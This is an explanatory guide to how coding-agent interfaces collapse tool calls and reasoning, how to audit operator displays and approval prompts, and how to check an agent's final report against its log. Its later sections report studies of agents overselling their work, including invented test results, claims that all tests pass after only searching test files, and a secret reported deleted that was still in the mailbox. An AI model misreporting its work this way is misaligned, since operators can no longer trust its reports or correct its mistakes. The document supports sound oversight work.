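The operator also sees the lead agent's own work in shortened form. A coding agent can read dozens of files in a few minutes, and many interfaces collapse those tool calls into a line such as "Read 3 files". The line shows what kind of action the agent took and how many times, but not which files it read, how much of each it received or what the calls returned. It also may not show that a call failed.

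According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default collapses calls to an outside service into a line like "Called slack 3 times". The operator can't tell from this whether the agent read three messages or posted them.

### The same line for two different agents

Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to fix how an online shop rounds refunds. Her screen looks identical in the two invented sessions below.

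| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | "Read 3 files", "Searched for 1 pattern" | "Read 3 files", "Searched for 1 pattern" |
| Files | refund.py, rounding.py, test_refunds.py | refund_form.py, refund_emails.py, refund.py |
| Amount received | All of each file | All of the first two, 60 of 240 lines of refund.py |
| Search for "round_amount" | Four matches | No matches, because the search timed out |
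| Next step | Corrects the existing function | Writes a second rounding function |

If the display had named the files, the operator might have stopped the second agent early, since two of its three files deal with a web form and emails. The failed search would have been harder to catch. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's searches could time out and return an empty result without an error until version 2.1.23, in January 2026. A user of Google's developer forum described a similar fault in *[BUG/Windows] grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths (Workaround included)*. The agent concluded from the false result that the code it was looking for did not exist and, by the user's account, started destroying existing code.

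Expanding the line wouldn't expose either fault, because the detailed view would also show an empty result. The operator would have to run the search again herself.

A short message can also mislead an operator about whether a tool call ran, since someone who sees only a denial could easily assume that nothing happened. According to Anthropic, since 8 October 2026, when a mod denies a call after the tool has run, Claude Code has notified both the operator and the model that the tool ran and a plugin withheld its result.

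The counts an interface displays can be wrong. On Windows, a display fault made Claude Code's line counts always show 1 until version 2.1.47, in February 2026. That release also corrected an inflated count of tool uses. If this was the fault carrotRakko reported, the higher figure displayed while the subagent ran was the wrong one.

### The dispute over Claude Code 2.1.20

Claude Code used to name each file it read. Tessl, which makes a package manager for agent skills, describes an example from *Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down*, a blog post by a developer called Yoshi. The old display listed package.json, tsconfig.json and README.md, with the number of lines read from each. From version 2.1.20, released on 27 January 2026, the operator saw only the number of files read and had to press a key to see the rest. Anthropic's release notes mention that "Reading" now changes to "Read" when the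 work finishes, but not that the file names were removed.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the change on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that early versions could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but the model now often worked for minutes, hours or days. The output could overwhelm a terminal, which has little space and only one font size, and people needed to pick out what mattered. He said his team had used the new display for over a month before releasing it and that most users preferred it, but conceded that it had "missed the mark" for some.

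Many of the developers who replied to Cherny wanted the file names so they could catch mistakes early. steinnes had often used them to decide when to interrupt and supply more context. btown, a chief technology officer, explained that in a large codebase, files containing the word "payment" may belong to different parts of the business. btown wanted to check in the first three seconds that the agent was looking in the right place, then switch to another task. Wowfunhappy asked how the number of files could ever help anyone redirect the model.

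A chief technology officer who uses a screen reader made a more serious complaint to Boris Cherny: sighted people can skip text they don't need, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. The user now had to choose between a count that revealed nothing and a verbose mode that read out subagent transcripts, reasoning and whole files.

Cherny's team responded by changing verbose mode to show file paths without the reasoning or hook output, and planned to remove the full subagent output in a later release. Users could press Ctrl+O to see the extra detail. But people who remembered the old verbose mode kept telling Cherny they didn't want verbose mode, and he agreed that his team probably should have renamed it.

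File names also matter after a session has ended. According to the documentation of *Show File in Collapsed Read*, an unofficial patch that restores them, collapsed lines make a session's history harder to skim. Claude Code showed the names while it worked but discarded them when the line collapsed. After more than three reads, however, the patch shows only the last file and the number of others, which isn't enough for a security reviewer who needs every name to check whether an agent opened a file of passwords.

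Cherny's argument about space seems right for file contents and long search results. It is much weaker for file names, since three of them usually fit on one line. He also gives no figures for the users' preference, and people can prefer a screen that shows less even when it leaves them less informed.

On 17 February, version 2.1.45 began showing the current file or search pattern beneath the summary while the agent was working on it. This helps someone like btown, who watches the first few seconds, but not an operator who comes back ten minutes later. In the next day's release, Anthropic made this text fit narrow terminals by cutting off its beginning. Paths begin with folder names, so "payments/index.ts" and "onboarding/index.ts" could both lose the folder name that distinguishes them.

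### Is a detail visible if it is one click away?

Cursor made a similar change to its Agents window. In *Not being able to see what the agent is doing* (abdoomalik), a user describes reading the agent's thoughts during each task so he could stop it when it started from a wrong assumption, which he said happened in almost five requests out of ten. He believed Cursor had removed this view. A staff member replied that the agent still streamed its reasoning, tool calls and edits, but that the window now grouped them more densely, "so the detail now sits behind a click". The user was satisfied after he found the Tool Call Density setting, which makes edits and terminal commands appear in the conversation as they happen.

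The staff member's answer was accurate, but the complaint is good evidence that expandable details shouldn't be treated as visible. This user had relied on the reasoning view for every task, yet he thought it was gone when it collapsed. Someone who started using Cursor after the change would have less reason to look for the setting.

An operator also needs a way to choose which lines to expand. Suppose a session contains 40 collapsed lines, and one hides a read of the wrong file. If all 40 look alike and she opens four at random, she has a 10 per cent chance of opening the one that matters, and she still has to notice the mistake. If each line named its files, she could skim all 40 in less time than it takes to open four.

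Collapsing has benefits. In *Love the new finding information in codebase UI!*, a Cursor user praised a compact search display because it stopped results from flooding the chat, and a staff member agreed that the flooding had been a problem. An operator who doesn't have to scroll past hundreds of search results is more likely to notice an unexpected edit. The best compromise is probably to show what the agent searched for and how many matches it found, and to collapse the matches.

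Edits are harder to check because the operator often has to judge the text of the change. In *Chat now hides code changes. Only shows file*, a user complained that Cursor listed the changed file but required a click to see the code. An operator can catch an edit to the wrong file from the file name alone, but has to see the code to tell whether the change itself is good.

A missing detail can also be a bug. *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat* gives two possible causes for missing filenames in Cursor. A user suspected long paths, while staff suspected an add-on that made many tool calls. Neither explanation was certain, so a reviewer who finds a "Read" call with no filename should check the log before concluding that the developer meant to hide it.

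Since 19 October 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Code's extension for VS Code has also collapsed whole agents, showing each background subagent as a single status line, with its full transcript in the task list. A developer could measure how often people open such details by logging the clicks. The useful comparison is between how often operators expand lines that hide a problem and how often they expand lines that don't. The 184 people who reacted to the request for file names in Claude Code clearly wanted them, but that number doesn't show how many operators would open a collapsed line.

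### Full, summarised and hidden reasoning

Some interfaces show the model's intermediate reasoning in full. Claude Code has collapsed it behind the line "Thinking (ctrl+o to expand)", and another unofficial patch, *Always Show Thinking*, replaces that line with the reasoning itself. Most of OpenAI's reasoning models can supply a summary of their reasoning. Willison's command-line tool shows this summary in a different colour from the answer.

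A model provider may also withhold the original text of the reasoning. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on a cryptography blog, examines two providers that send the reasoning to the operator's computer as an encrypted block, which the harness returns on the next turn. The block grows when the model reasons more, so a reviewer can at least estimate how much reasoning took place.

At workshops in London in May 2026, some developers said they felt pushed out of programming and pointed out that recent versions of Claude Code no longer displayed the agent's ongoing chain of thought. This account comes from Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

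One of the developers who replied to Cherny, trb, used the reasoning to catch steps the model skipped. The model would often write that it needed to look at several things to understand a problem, and then not look at them. trb could interrupt and make it look. This check works even if the reasoning is a poor guide to what drives the model, because the operator only compares the stated plan with the tool calls that follow.

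Using the reasoning to explain an action is riskier. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave models questions with hints to the answer. When a model used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But an operator shouldn't assume that the reasons on her screen are complete, or that they are the ones that mattered.

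Summarizing the reasoning can also introduce errors. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in 2025, it said that a smaller model condensed their longer reasoning. The original reasoning may have discussed an operator's instruction at length even if the summary doesn't mention it.

To find out what the agent had in its context, an operator can check the claims in its reasoning against the captured request. Suppose the agent in the refund example writes "refund.py already handles negative amounts". If the request contains only the first 60 lines of the file and the code for negative amounts comes later, the agent may have guessed from the file's name.

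It also makes sense to act on worrying reasoning more readily than on reassuring reasoning. If the agent writes that it will delete a folder because nobody uses it, pausing to check takes the operator only a minute. If it writes that it has confirmed nobody uses the folder, she should look for a search that confirms this before she approves the deletion.

### Approving a call without seeing all of it

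An approval prompt should at least show the operator the whole action. In March 2026 Anthropic fixed a prompt that didn't. If the agent asked to move to a folder outside the project and then run a command there, the prompt offered only "Yes, allow reading from" that folder and didn't show the command. An operator who thought she was allowing the agent to read some files could have been allowing it to delete them. The same release fixed a dialog for trusting a new project, which had silently enabled every outside tool server listed in the project's settings.

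Even a careful reader can approve only what a permission prompt shows. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, told Willison that with the first version she read every prompt extremely carefully and often asked whether the agent had checked a particular file.

Several changes to Claude Code in the autumn of 2026 dealt with this problem:

- When several requests pile up, the prompt now shows a count such as "2 of 5". Since 1 October the oldest has appeared first, so a new request no longer covers the one the operator is reading. Requests with a countdown still open on top.
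- A repository can contain a link that makes a file appear to be in one place when it is really in another. If a shell command would write through such a link to a sensitive file or outside the project, the harness now names the real destination and waits for a person.
- For the text-editing command "sed -i", the prompt used to show a simulated preview of the edit. Since 22 October it has shown the ordinary command prompt, and the command runs as written. The preview was probably easier to read, but it was a prediction of what the command would do.
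- The permissions dialog has a "Recently blocked" list, from which the operator can approve calls that the harness stopped. Since 30 October it has refused to approve any call she can't read in full, even if the only obstacle is that her terminal window is too short.

The refusal is the strongest of these protections because it works even if the operator doesn't notice that text is missing. Anthropic describes it only for that list, so a tester should also try an overlong command in the ordinary prompt. Even with the refusal, the operator may not read all the text, and the dangerous part of a very long command may be near the end.

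Sometimes seeing the full command isn't enough. A prompt can easily show all of "python migrate.py", but the command's effects depend on a file the operator may never have opened. The prompt could also show how recently the agent changed that file, so she would at least know whether she needs to read it.

She may also think she has attached a condition to her approval. If she answers "Yes" in Claude Code and adds a comment, the harness runs the action first and sends the comment to the model after the result, according to Anthropic. A comment such as "but only on the test database" arrives too late to restrict that action. Answering "No" with the same comment is safer, because the model can then propose a new command.

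Many actions no longer prompt the operator for approval. Since 28 September, new terminal and VS Code sessions have started in auto mode unless someone has configured another mode. Before Anthropic added a notice on 3 November, the main view showed nothing when the automatic check gave no answer about a subagent's tool call. An audit of approvals should therefore include the calls that the operator was never asked to approve.

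### The audit

1. List the decisions the operator makes while the agent works, such as stopping it, repeating an instruction or approving a command.
2. For each decision, write down the facts she needs. It is best to do this before looking at the interface, since it is easy to leave out a fact that the screen has never shown.
3. Open a session with the default settings and a window of ordinary size. Mark each fact as on screen, one click away or absent.
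4. Check the marks by changing one fact at a time. For example, ask the agent to read refund.py in one session and refund_form.py in another. If the default screens differ, the fact is on screen. If only the expanded views differ, it is one click away, and if neither differs, it is absent.
5. For every fact behind a click, record the number of keystrokes and the seconds it takes to reach. One user told Cherny that Ctrl+O showed details for only the last four messages, and that the rest needed Ctrl+E.
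6. Compare that time with how long the operator has before the agent acts. A file name that takes ten seconds to find is no help if the agent edits the file after five.

For the refund example, in an imagined interface that collapses reads and searches, the result might look like this:

| Decision | Fact the operator needs | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent or let it continue | Which files it has read | One click away |
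| | How much of refund.py it received | One click away |
| | Whether the rounding function exists | Absent; she has to search for it |
| Repeat the instruction about rounding | Whether the instruction is still in the context | Absent; it takes a captured request |
| Approve "python migrate.py" | The full command | On screen |
| | What migrate.py does | Absent; she has to open the file |

A developer can leave some facts off the screen. The most urgent to show are those the operator needs before an action she can't undo, so here the contents of migrate.py come first. The file names come next, because they take up little room and showing them could have stopped the second agent before it wrote its extra function.

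The tester should repeat the audit in a narrow window and with a screen reader. A narrow terminal may cut the folder from a file path, and a screen reader may take several minutes to reach a detail that a sighted operator finds in two seconds.

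## How to compare the agent's final report with its log

When an interface collapses the agent's steps into a few lines, the agent's closing message is usually the fullest account left on the screen. An operator who comes back after an hour will probably read that message, glance at the changed files and decide whether to accept the work. Unlike the light at Three Mile Island, the message comes from the system the operator is trying to judge, so the same misunderstanding can make both the work and the report wrong.

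### Plan, log and report

The 355,942 tool calls mentioned earlier come from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while coding agents worked in their repositories. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a version with 5,851 sessions, 83 per cent of them from Claude Code. They compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its last message, which they treated as its report.

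The figure of one action in eleven is an average (9.4 per cent of the logged actions). The rate was 1.6 percentage points lower when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, a difference too small for an operator to use as a warning sign.

The researchers also gave a language model each report without the log and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. The lists scored an average of 0.20 against the logs, where 1 means that every type appeared the right number of times, so someone reading only the report could recover about a fifth of the log. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to be closer to the plan than their actions were.

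### The measures on a short session

The researchers sort actions into six types, including READ, WRITE and EXECUTE (running a command or a test). P, L and R are the sequences of types in the plan, log and report, and |P| is the number of items in P. LCS(P, L) is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both P and L in the same order, even if other items come in between.

- Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|. This is the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in the planned order.
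- Omission = 1 − (logged actions that match a claim in the report) / |L|.
- Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|. A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than the log.

In this invented session, an operator asks an agent to fix how a shop rounds discounts.

| Record | Contents | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read discount.py, correct the rounding, run the tests | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
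| Log | Reads discount.py, cart.py and test_discount.py; edits discount.py; reads it again; edits cart.py and discount.py; reads cart.py | READ, READ, READ, WRITE, READ, WRITE, WRITE, READ |
| Report | "I read discount.py, corrected the rounding and ran the tests" | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |

The log contains the first two of the three planned steps but no test run, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Two of the eight logged actions match a claim in the report, so omission is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33, because the report includes all three planned steps and the log contains only two.

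If the agent had finished by running "git status", which lists changed files, the log would have ended with EXECUTE. Divergence and repair would both have fallen to zero, although the agent still hadn't run the tests. Similarly, in a real session from the study, an agent wrote "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files. Repair compares the order of broad types of action, so it can't show whether a claim is true.

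Across 2,327 sessions, divergence and repair had a correlation of 0.55. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed this result, so it doesn't seem to arise just because a short log has room for less of both the plan and the report. The drift seems real, but it isn't universal. Repair was positive in 39 per cent of sessions, and its median was zero. The researchers do not infer that agents intended to mislead anyone.

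### What the omission rate leaves out

The omission rate depends heavily on how the researchers count. They match each claim to at most one action, and the median report contained four claims while the median session had 59 actions. With those numbers, the omission rate can't fall below 1 − 4/59 = 0.93, however good the report is. If an agent writes "updated all twelve files that call this function", the researchers count only one of those edits as reported. The recovery score has a similar problem, because an accurate list of four actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59.

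Treating only the last message as the report probably makes the agent appear to omit even more than it did. The log covers the whole session, but the operator has often read several closing messages before the last one, and those may have reported what the last one leaves out. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of five developer messages in Claude Code sessions.

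The report doesn't need to mention most actions, such as opening cart.py twice. It matters more whether the report leaves out things the operator needs to know. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 37 programming tasks. A model wrote questions about the state of each task, such as what had failed and which risks remained. A model then answered 52 per cent of them correctly from the agent's accumulated reports and 93 per cent from the agent's full context. On questions that two models both considered relevant to a supervisor, the figures were 55 and 91 per cent.

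The gap remained after successful repairs. In one session, an agent working on the web framework Django found that a password change could cause a server error when some users returned on another device, but its reports never conveyed this risk. Agents answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly when asked directly, but an operator who hasn't heard of a problem is unlikely to ask about it.

Missing detail was a bigger problem than missing topics. Two human annotators attributed 55 and 59 per cent of the lost information to topics the reports mentioned in too little detail. Adding evidence from the log helped, but adding another bare mention made no measurable difference. Counting mentions can therefore exaggerate an omission or miss a serious one. Xu and colleagues used models as readers, so their percentages don't directly show what a person would understand.

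### A claim checker that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false. They used simple rules to check claims that named a file or command, and a language model to judge most of the others. Using both, they found no support in the log for 35.3 per cent of claims.

The researchers then judged 99 of the claims by hand before seeing the model's verdicts on them. The model had found support for 66 of these claims, but the researchers found support for only 36. The researchers and the model agreed on 55 of the 99. Cohen's kappa was 0.19, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The model accepted 37 claims that the researchers rejected, and rejected seven that they accepted.

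The researchers therefore treat 35.3 per cent as a lower bound at most and draw no conclusion about how often reports are false. The hand-coded figures can't replace it, because the sample deliberately covered the model's different kinds of verdict and doesn't represent claims in general. Their omission rate uses the matches between claims and actions rather than these verdicts, and a lenient checker would make reports look more complete.

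### How often agents oversell their work

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a model to check 4,788 SWE-chat sessions for "overselling", which meant giving a reasonable user the impression that the work was more complete, or better checked, than the evidence supported. The model flagged overselling in 34.7 per cent of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8 per cent. Severe cases had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or were flagrant, such as invented test results. In 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 5.7 and 0.1 per cent. Differences in tasks, users and models could all have contributed to the gap.

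Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, had people check 435 reports from the same collection, and the checkers found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent. That is close to Transluce's 34.7 per cent despite the different methods, which is somewhat reassuring, but both samples come from developers who chose to publish their sessions. Most of the sessions Transluce judged used Claude Opus 4.6, so the rates may differ for current models.

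Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, and counted only problems that the developer objected to. Of the 16,118 problems they found, 22.6 per cent involved an agent misreporting its own work. The count therefore leaves out every false report that the developer believed. Misreporting made up a growing share of the problems between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of problems fell, so agents didn't necessarily misreport more often.

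Most false claims seem to exaggerate real work. Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a challenge, and 69 per cent of them overstated success. In one case an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed.

An agent's admission of failure is probably safer to believe than its claim of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, all nine reports that the records contradicted had claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure were contradicted.

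### Omission, false claim or honest error

A reviewer who finds a fault in a report can usually classify it by comparing the log with the request that produced the report.

| Fault | What the log contains | What the context contained when the agent wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An important event that the report leaves out | The same event |
| False claim | Evidence against the claim, or no action that could support it | Evidence against the claim, or nothing to support it |
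| Honest error | A result that appears to support the claim | That result, without the information that would correct it |

In the discount session, "ran the tests" is a false claim. If the agent had run a script that silently skipped half the tests and returned "all passed", repeating that result would have been an honest error. Leaving out three failures that were still in its context would have been an omission.

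The log alone can make an honest error look like concealment. Suppose a test fails at the 20th model call, compaction removes the failure from the agent's context at the 40th, and the agent reports success at the 60th. The failure is still in the log, but it was no longer in the agent's context when the agent wrote the report. The reviewer should then read the compaction summary, because the model may have introduced the error there.

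Transluce asks whether anything could have misled the agent, such as a misleading exit code or a partial result. In one session, a faulty tool returned sixteen empty answers to questions the agent had asked the user. The agent recorded a specific decision for each question and saved the decisions for other agents to follow. Although the tool caused the empty answers, nothing in them could have suggested those decisions.

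Sometimes the evidence is in neither the report nor the log. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that was supposed to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local mail program and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. This was partly an honest error, because the reset had succeeded, but the agent hadn't checked the mailbox.

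An agent may have done something even if its log has no entry for it. Tang and colleagues discarded nearly 14,000 of their software's initial findings as unsupported. More than a third of these were claims that an agent had failed to do something it might have done outside the recorded chat. Among the problems they kept, they couldn't determine from the conversation what caused 48 per cent of the inaccurate reports.

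### Tying each claim to the log

1. Split the closing message into separate claims. "Fixed the rounding and all tests pass" contains two. Include earlier messages from the session if the operator is relying on them.
2. Start with the claims that affect a decision, such as whether to merge, deploy or delete something.
3. For a claim about an action, find the tool call that performed it and write down its number. Check the target as well as the type of action, since an edit to the wrong file is still an edit.
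4. For a claim about an outcome, find the call that verified it and read the complete result. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that filtered a code checker's output down to a line saying it had checked 236 files, then reported "All clean". The line showed only that the check had run.
5. Make sure that nothing relevant changed after the check. In *AgentSWE*, an agent vouched for a program whose final file differed from every version it had run.
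6. For a claim that the agent left something alone, search the whole log and compare the files before and after. Shell commands can change files without an obvious "edit" entry.
7. For a claim about another system, look at that system. A successful push doesn't establish that the right pull request received it.
8. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted, unsupported or impossible to determine. A subagent's closing message is another report, so follow its claims back to the subagent's own log.
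9. Work in the other direction to find omissions. List the errors, failed tests, skipped steps and irreversible commands in the log, and check that the report explains the important ones in enough detail to act on.

In the discount session, the first two claims match log entries 1 and 4. The third has no matching entry, so the operator should run the tests before accepting the change. Checking the log entries against the report also reveals an edit to cart.py that the agent never mentioned.

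### What checking costs

The accumulated reports in Xu and colleagues' study averaged 6,564 characters, and the full terminal history averaged 25,477. At an ordinary reading speed of about 1,200 characters a minute, the reports take roughly five and a half minutes to read and the history takes 21. Even the full history gives an incomplete account, since the model answered only 74 per cent of the questions correctly from it.

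Checking selected claims is quicker than checking them all. At two minutes per claim, checking all four claims in a typical report takes eight minutes. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with a false or unsupported claim after a user had challenged it took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. If 37 per cent of reports lead to such a follow-up, the average is just under five minutes per report, less than the time needed to check every claim. But this estimate leaves out the operator's own time and any harm from false claims that nobody notices. It makes sense to check every claim that a deployment depends on, but only a few for a change that is easy to undo.

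Software can do some of the searching. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that links claims in a report to the actions, files and checks behind them. In one session, the final report mentioned a single passing test run, while the linked records showed which test had checked which behaviour. A model creates many of the links and can get them wrong, so the tool keeps the original records available. Kim and colleagues demonstrate it on two sessions but do not measure whether it saves reviewers time or merely makes them more confident.

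Yang and colleagues built a checker that uses GPT-6 Astra and a list of common reporting errors. It found 87 per cent of the claims their annotators had marked as false or unsupported, and it was right about 91 per cent of the claims it flagged. The same model found only 60 per cent when it was simply asked to find such claims. These results are much better than Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's, perhaps because the checkers used different models, instructions or records. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share some of the checker's errors. Before using an automatic checker, an organisation should have someone judge about a hundred claims from its own sessions without seeing the checker's verdicts, then count how many claims only the checker flagged and how many only the person did.

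## How to measure what operators believe the agent knows

To measure what an operator believes the agent knows, a researcher has to ask her whether the agent had a particular fact at a particular moment, and compare her answer with the context record. Logs can show that a display presented a message too early or left out a failed search, but not what the operator concluded. She may have realized that a line was misleading, or thought the agent was missing information when it had everything it needed.

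Asking operators how well they understand their agents is easy, but their answers depend heavily on how they are asked. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 73 per cent of the software practitioners surveyed believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour. In interviews for the same study, almost half of the participants described partial understanding or none.

### Two displays of one session

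The experiment starts with recorded sessions that include every model request. The researcher builds two versions of the screen from each recording, for example one that names every file the agent read and one that shows only the number of reads. Everything else stays the same, including the agent's messages and when they appear.

Live sessions would be more realistic than replays, but they would soon diverge. An operator who sees the wrong file name may stop the agent, and she is then supervising a different session from someone who saw only the count. A replay prevents this, but the operator can only watch and has nothing at stake. She may pay less attention than usual, or more because she knows that questions are coming.

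1. Choose about ten sessions with different kinds of gap, such as a message still in the queue, a rule lost in compaction, a partly read file and a subagent's finding that never reached the lead.
2. Show each participant every session once, half of them in each display. Swap the displays for half of the participants, so that neither display gets the easier sessions.
3. Stop the replay at unpredictable moments and ask three or four questions of the form "Had the agent seen X when it did Y?" One might be "Had the agent seen your message about the date format when it edited export.py?"
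4. After each answer, ask how sure the participant is, from 50 per cent (a guess) to 100 per cent (certain).
5. Score the answer against the context at the model call that produced Y. Leave out any fact that the record marks as "partly present" or "unknown".
6. At some of the pauses, also ask what she would do next, such as wait, repeat the instruction or press Stop. A wrong belief matters more if it would change what she does.

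The questions should cover many kinds of fact. If they were all about the operator's own messages, participants would soon watch the messages and neglect the files.

Wording can also give the answer away. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, McGuinness (2004) describes how his team wrote true-or-false statements for a multinational military exercise. People who knew nothing about the exercise guessed which statements were true from the wording alone, and the team rewrote those that contained clues. An intelligence specialist then checked that each statement mattered to the task. In an agent experiment, someone who hasn't watched the session should do no better than chance at judging the statements.

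Researchers have changed the interface of a coding agent while keeping the agent the same. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) used one model behind both of its interfaces, and *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) gave two groups the same software and tasks but removed a graph panel for one of them. Both tested people's understanding of the software rather than their beliefs about what the agent had seen. No published experiment seems to have varied only how much operators see of subagents. The replay design would suit an experiment that shows each subagent's closing message in one display and hides it in the other. To test message order, one display could place the operator's message where she typed it and the other where the agent received it.

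### Where the pauses come from

Mica Endsley, who proposed the three levels of situation awareness, developed the pause-and-ask method in the late 1980s for fighter simulators. The simulator stops without warning, the screens go blank, and the pilot answers questions about the situation. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's data. Endsley advised leaving the first three to five minutes uninterrupted, so that people can form a picture of what is happening, and waiting at least a minute between pauses.

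The method is still in use. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), researchers whited out a headset's display and paused a robot at three points in a task. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes a 24-minute flight task with freezes at random intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, so participants couldn't anticipate them.

Stopping people may change how they perform. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions. Neither a stop nor the expectation of one significantly changed how many aircraft they shot down or lost, though a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed with so few pilots. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) cites a later study in which interruptions worsened performance.

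They raise five other objections. Memories fade while people are answering. The questions interrupt the task people are supposed to be aware of. Skilled people act on knowledge they can't easily put into words. A few freezes miss what changes between them. A blank screen removes information that people normally look up instead of remembering.

The last objection is the most serious for agent interfaces, because an operator doesn't memorise a chat window. In a replay, the researcher can leave the frozen screen visible but locked, so that the participant can't scroll or expand anything. This also removes most of the problem of fading memory. A blank screen is still worth trying in a separate test, because an operator who has left to answer email must rely on memory. The pause itself is harder to make harmless, because it gives the participant time to think and may make her suspicious.

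de Winter and colleagues would rather track people's eyes. They had 86 people watch six dials and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. People who more often looked at a dial as its pointer crossed also detected more crossings (a correlation of 0.78), while freeze scores were only weakly related to performance. But looking at the right dial is most of what that task requires. An eye tracker can show that an operator looked at a delivery label, but not whether she understood what it meant for the agent's next step.

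Other results favour the freeze. Salmon and colleagues, in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, compared the freeze with interviews and post-task ratings in a military planning exercise. Only the freeze scores correlated with performance, and the three methods' scores didn't correlate with one another. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found the most extensive evidence of validity for question-based methods, especially Endsley's, but also concerns about their practicality. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) considers freezes impractical in very brief trials, but agent sessions usually last long enough for them.

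### Scoring the answers

A gap is a fact that the agent lacked when it acted. Each answer then falls into one of four groups.

| | Operator answers "No, it hadn't seen that" | Operator answers "Yes, it had" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacked the fact | Hit | Miss |
| The agent had the fact | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of gaps that the operator notices. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of facts the agent had that she mistakes for gaps. Neither is enough alone, because someone who answers "No" every time has a perfect hit rate.

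In McGuinness's exercise, one national team correctly accepted 81 per cent of the true statements, while the other four averaged 68 per cent. But that team also accepted 45 per cent of the false ones, more than any other team. Once McGuinness accounted for the team's greater readiness to answer "true", it was no better than the others at telling true statements from false ones.

Signal detection theory separates how well an operator can tell gaps from other facts and how readily she reports a gap. It assumes that each fact makes her suspicious to some degree, and that she reports a gap when her suspicion passes a threshold. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas. In them, z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

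- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F). This is the distance between her average suspicion of gaps and of other facts, in standard deviations. At 0 she can't tell them apart.
- Response criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2. This is the position of her threshold. A positive value means that she is reluctant to report a gap, and a negative value means that she reports one readily.

The two are independent only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for gaps and other facts, which may not be true. The distinction is still useful. Stanislaw and Todorov note that quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has moved. Remedies that work for a moved threshold would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing faults.

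Two further scores use the confidence ratings.

- Overconfidence = mean confidence − share of answers that are correct.
- Brier score = the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Two operators with the same overconfidence can have different Brier scores. For example, two operators might each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly. The first says 75 per cent every time. The second says 100 per cent for 50 answers, all correct, and 50 per cent for the rest, of which half are correct. Both have a mean confidence of 75 per cent and no overconfidence, but the first scores 0.19 and the second 0.13. The second operator's confidence is more useful because she can use it to decide which answers to check.

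McGuinness used five verbal levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", and had to convert them into numbers before comparing confidence with accuracy. He also cites research in which people rated their confidence better on a two-level scale than on a continuous one. Percentages are still preferable here because both scores require them, but steps of ten percentage points are probably precise enough.

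### An invented result

In this invented experiment, participants answer 100 questions with each display, and 40 of each hundred concern gaps.

| | Full display | Collapsed display |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps noticed | 30 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| False alarms | 12 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Hit rate | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Response criterion, c | 0.1 | 1.0 |
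| Correct answers | 78% | 71% |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 88% |
| Overconfidence | 2 points | 17 points |

For the full display, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.5 and c is about 0.1. For the collapsed display, z(0.35) is −0.39 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.3 and c is about 1.0.

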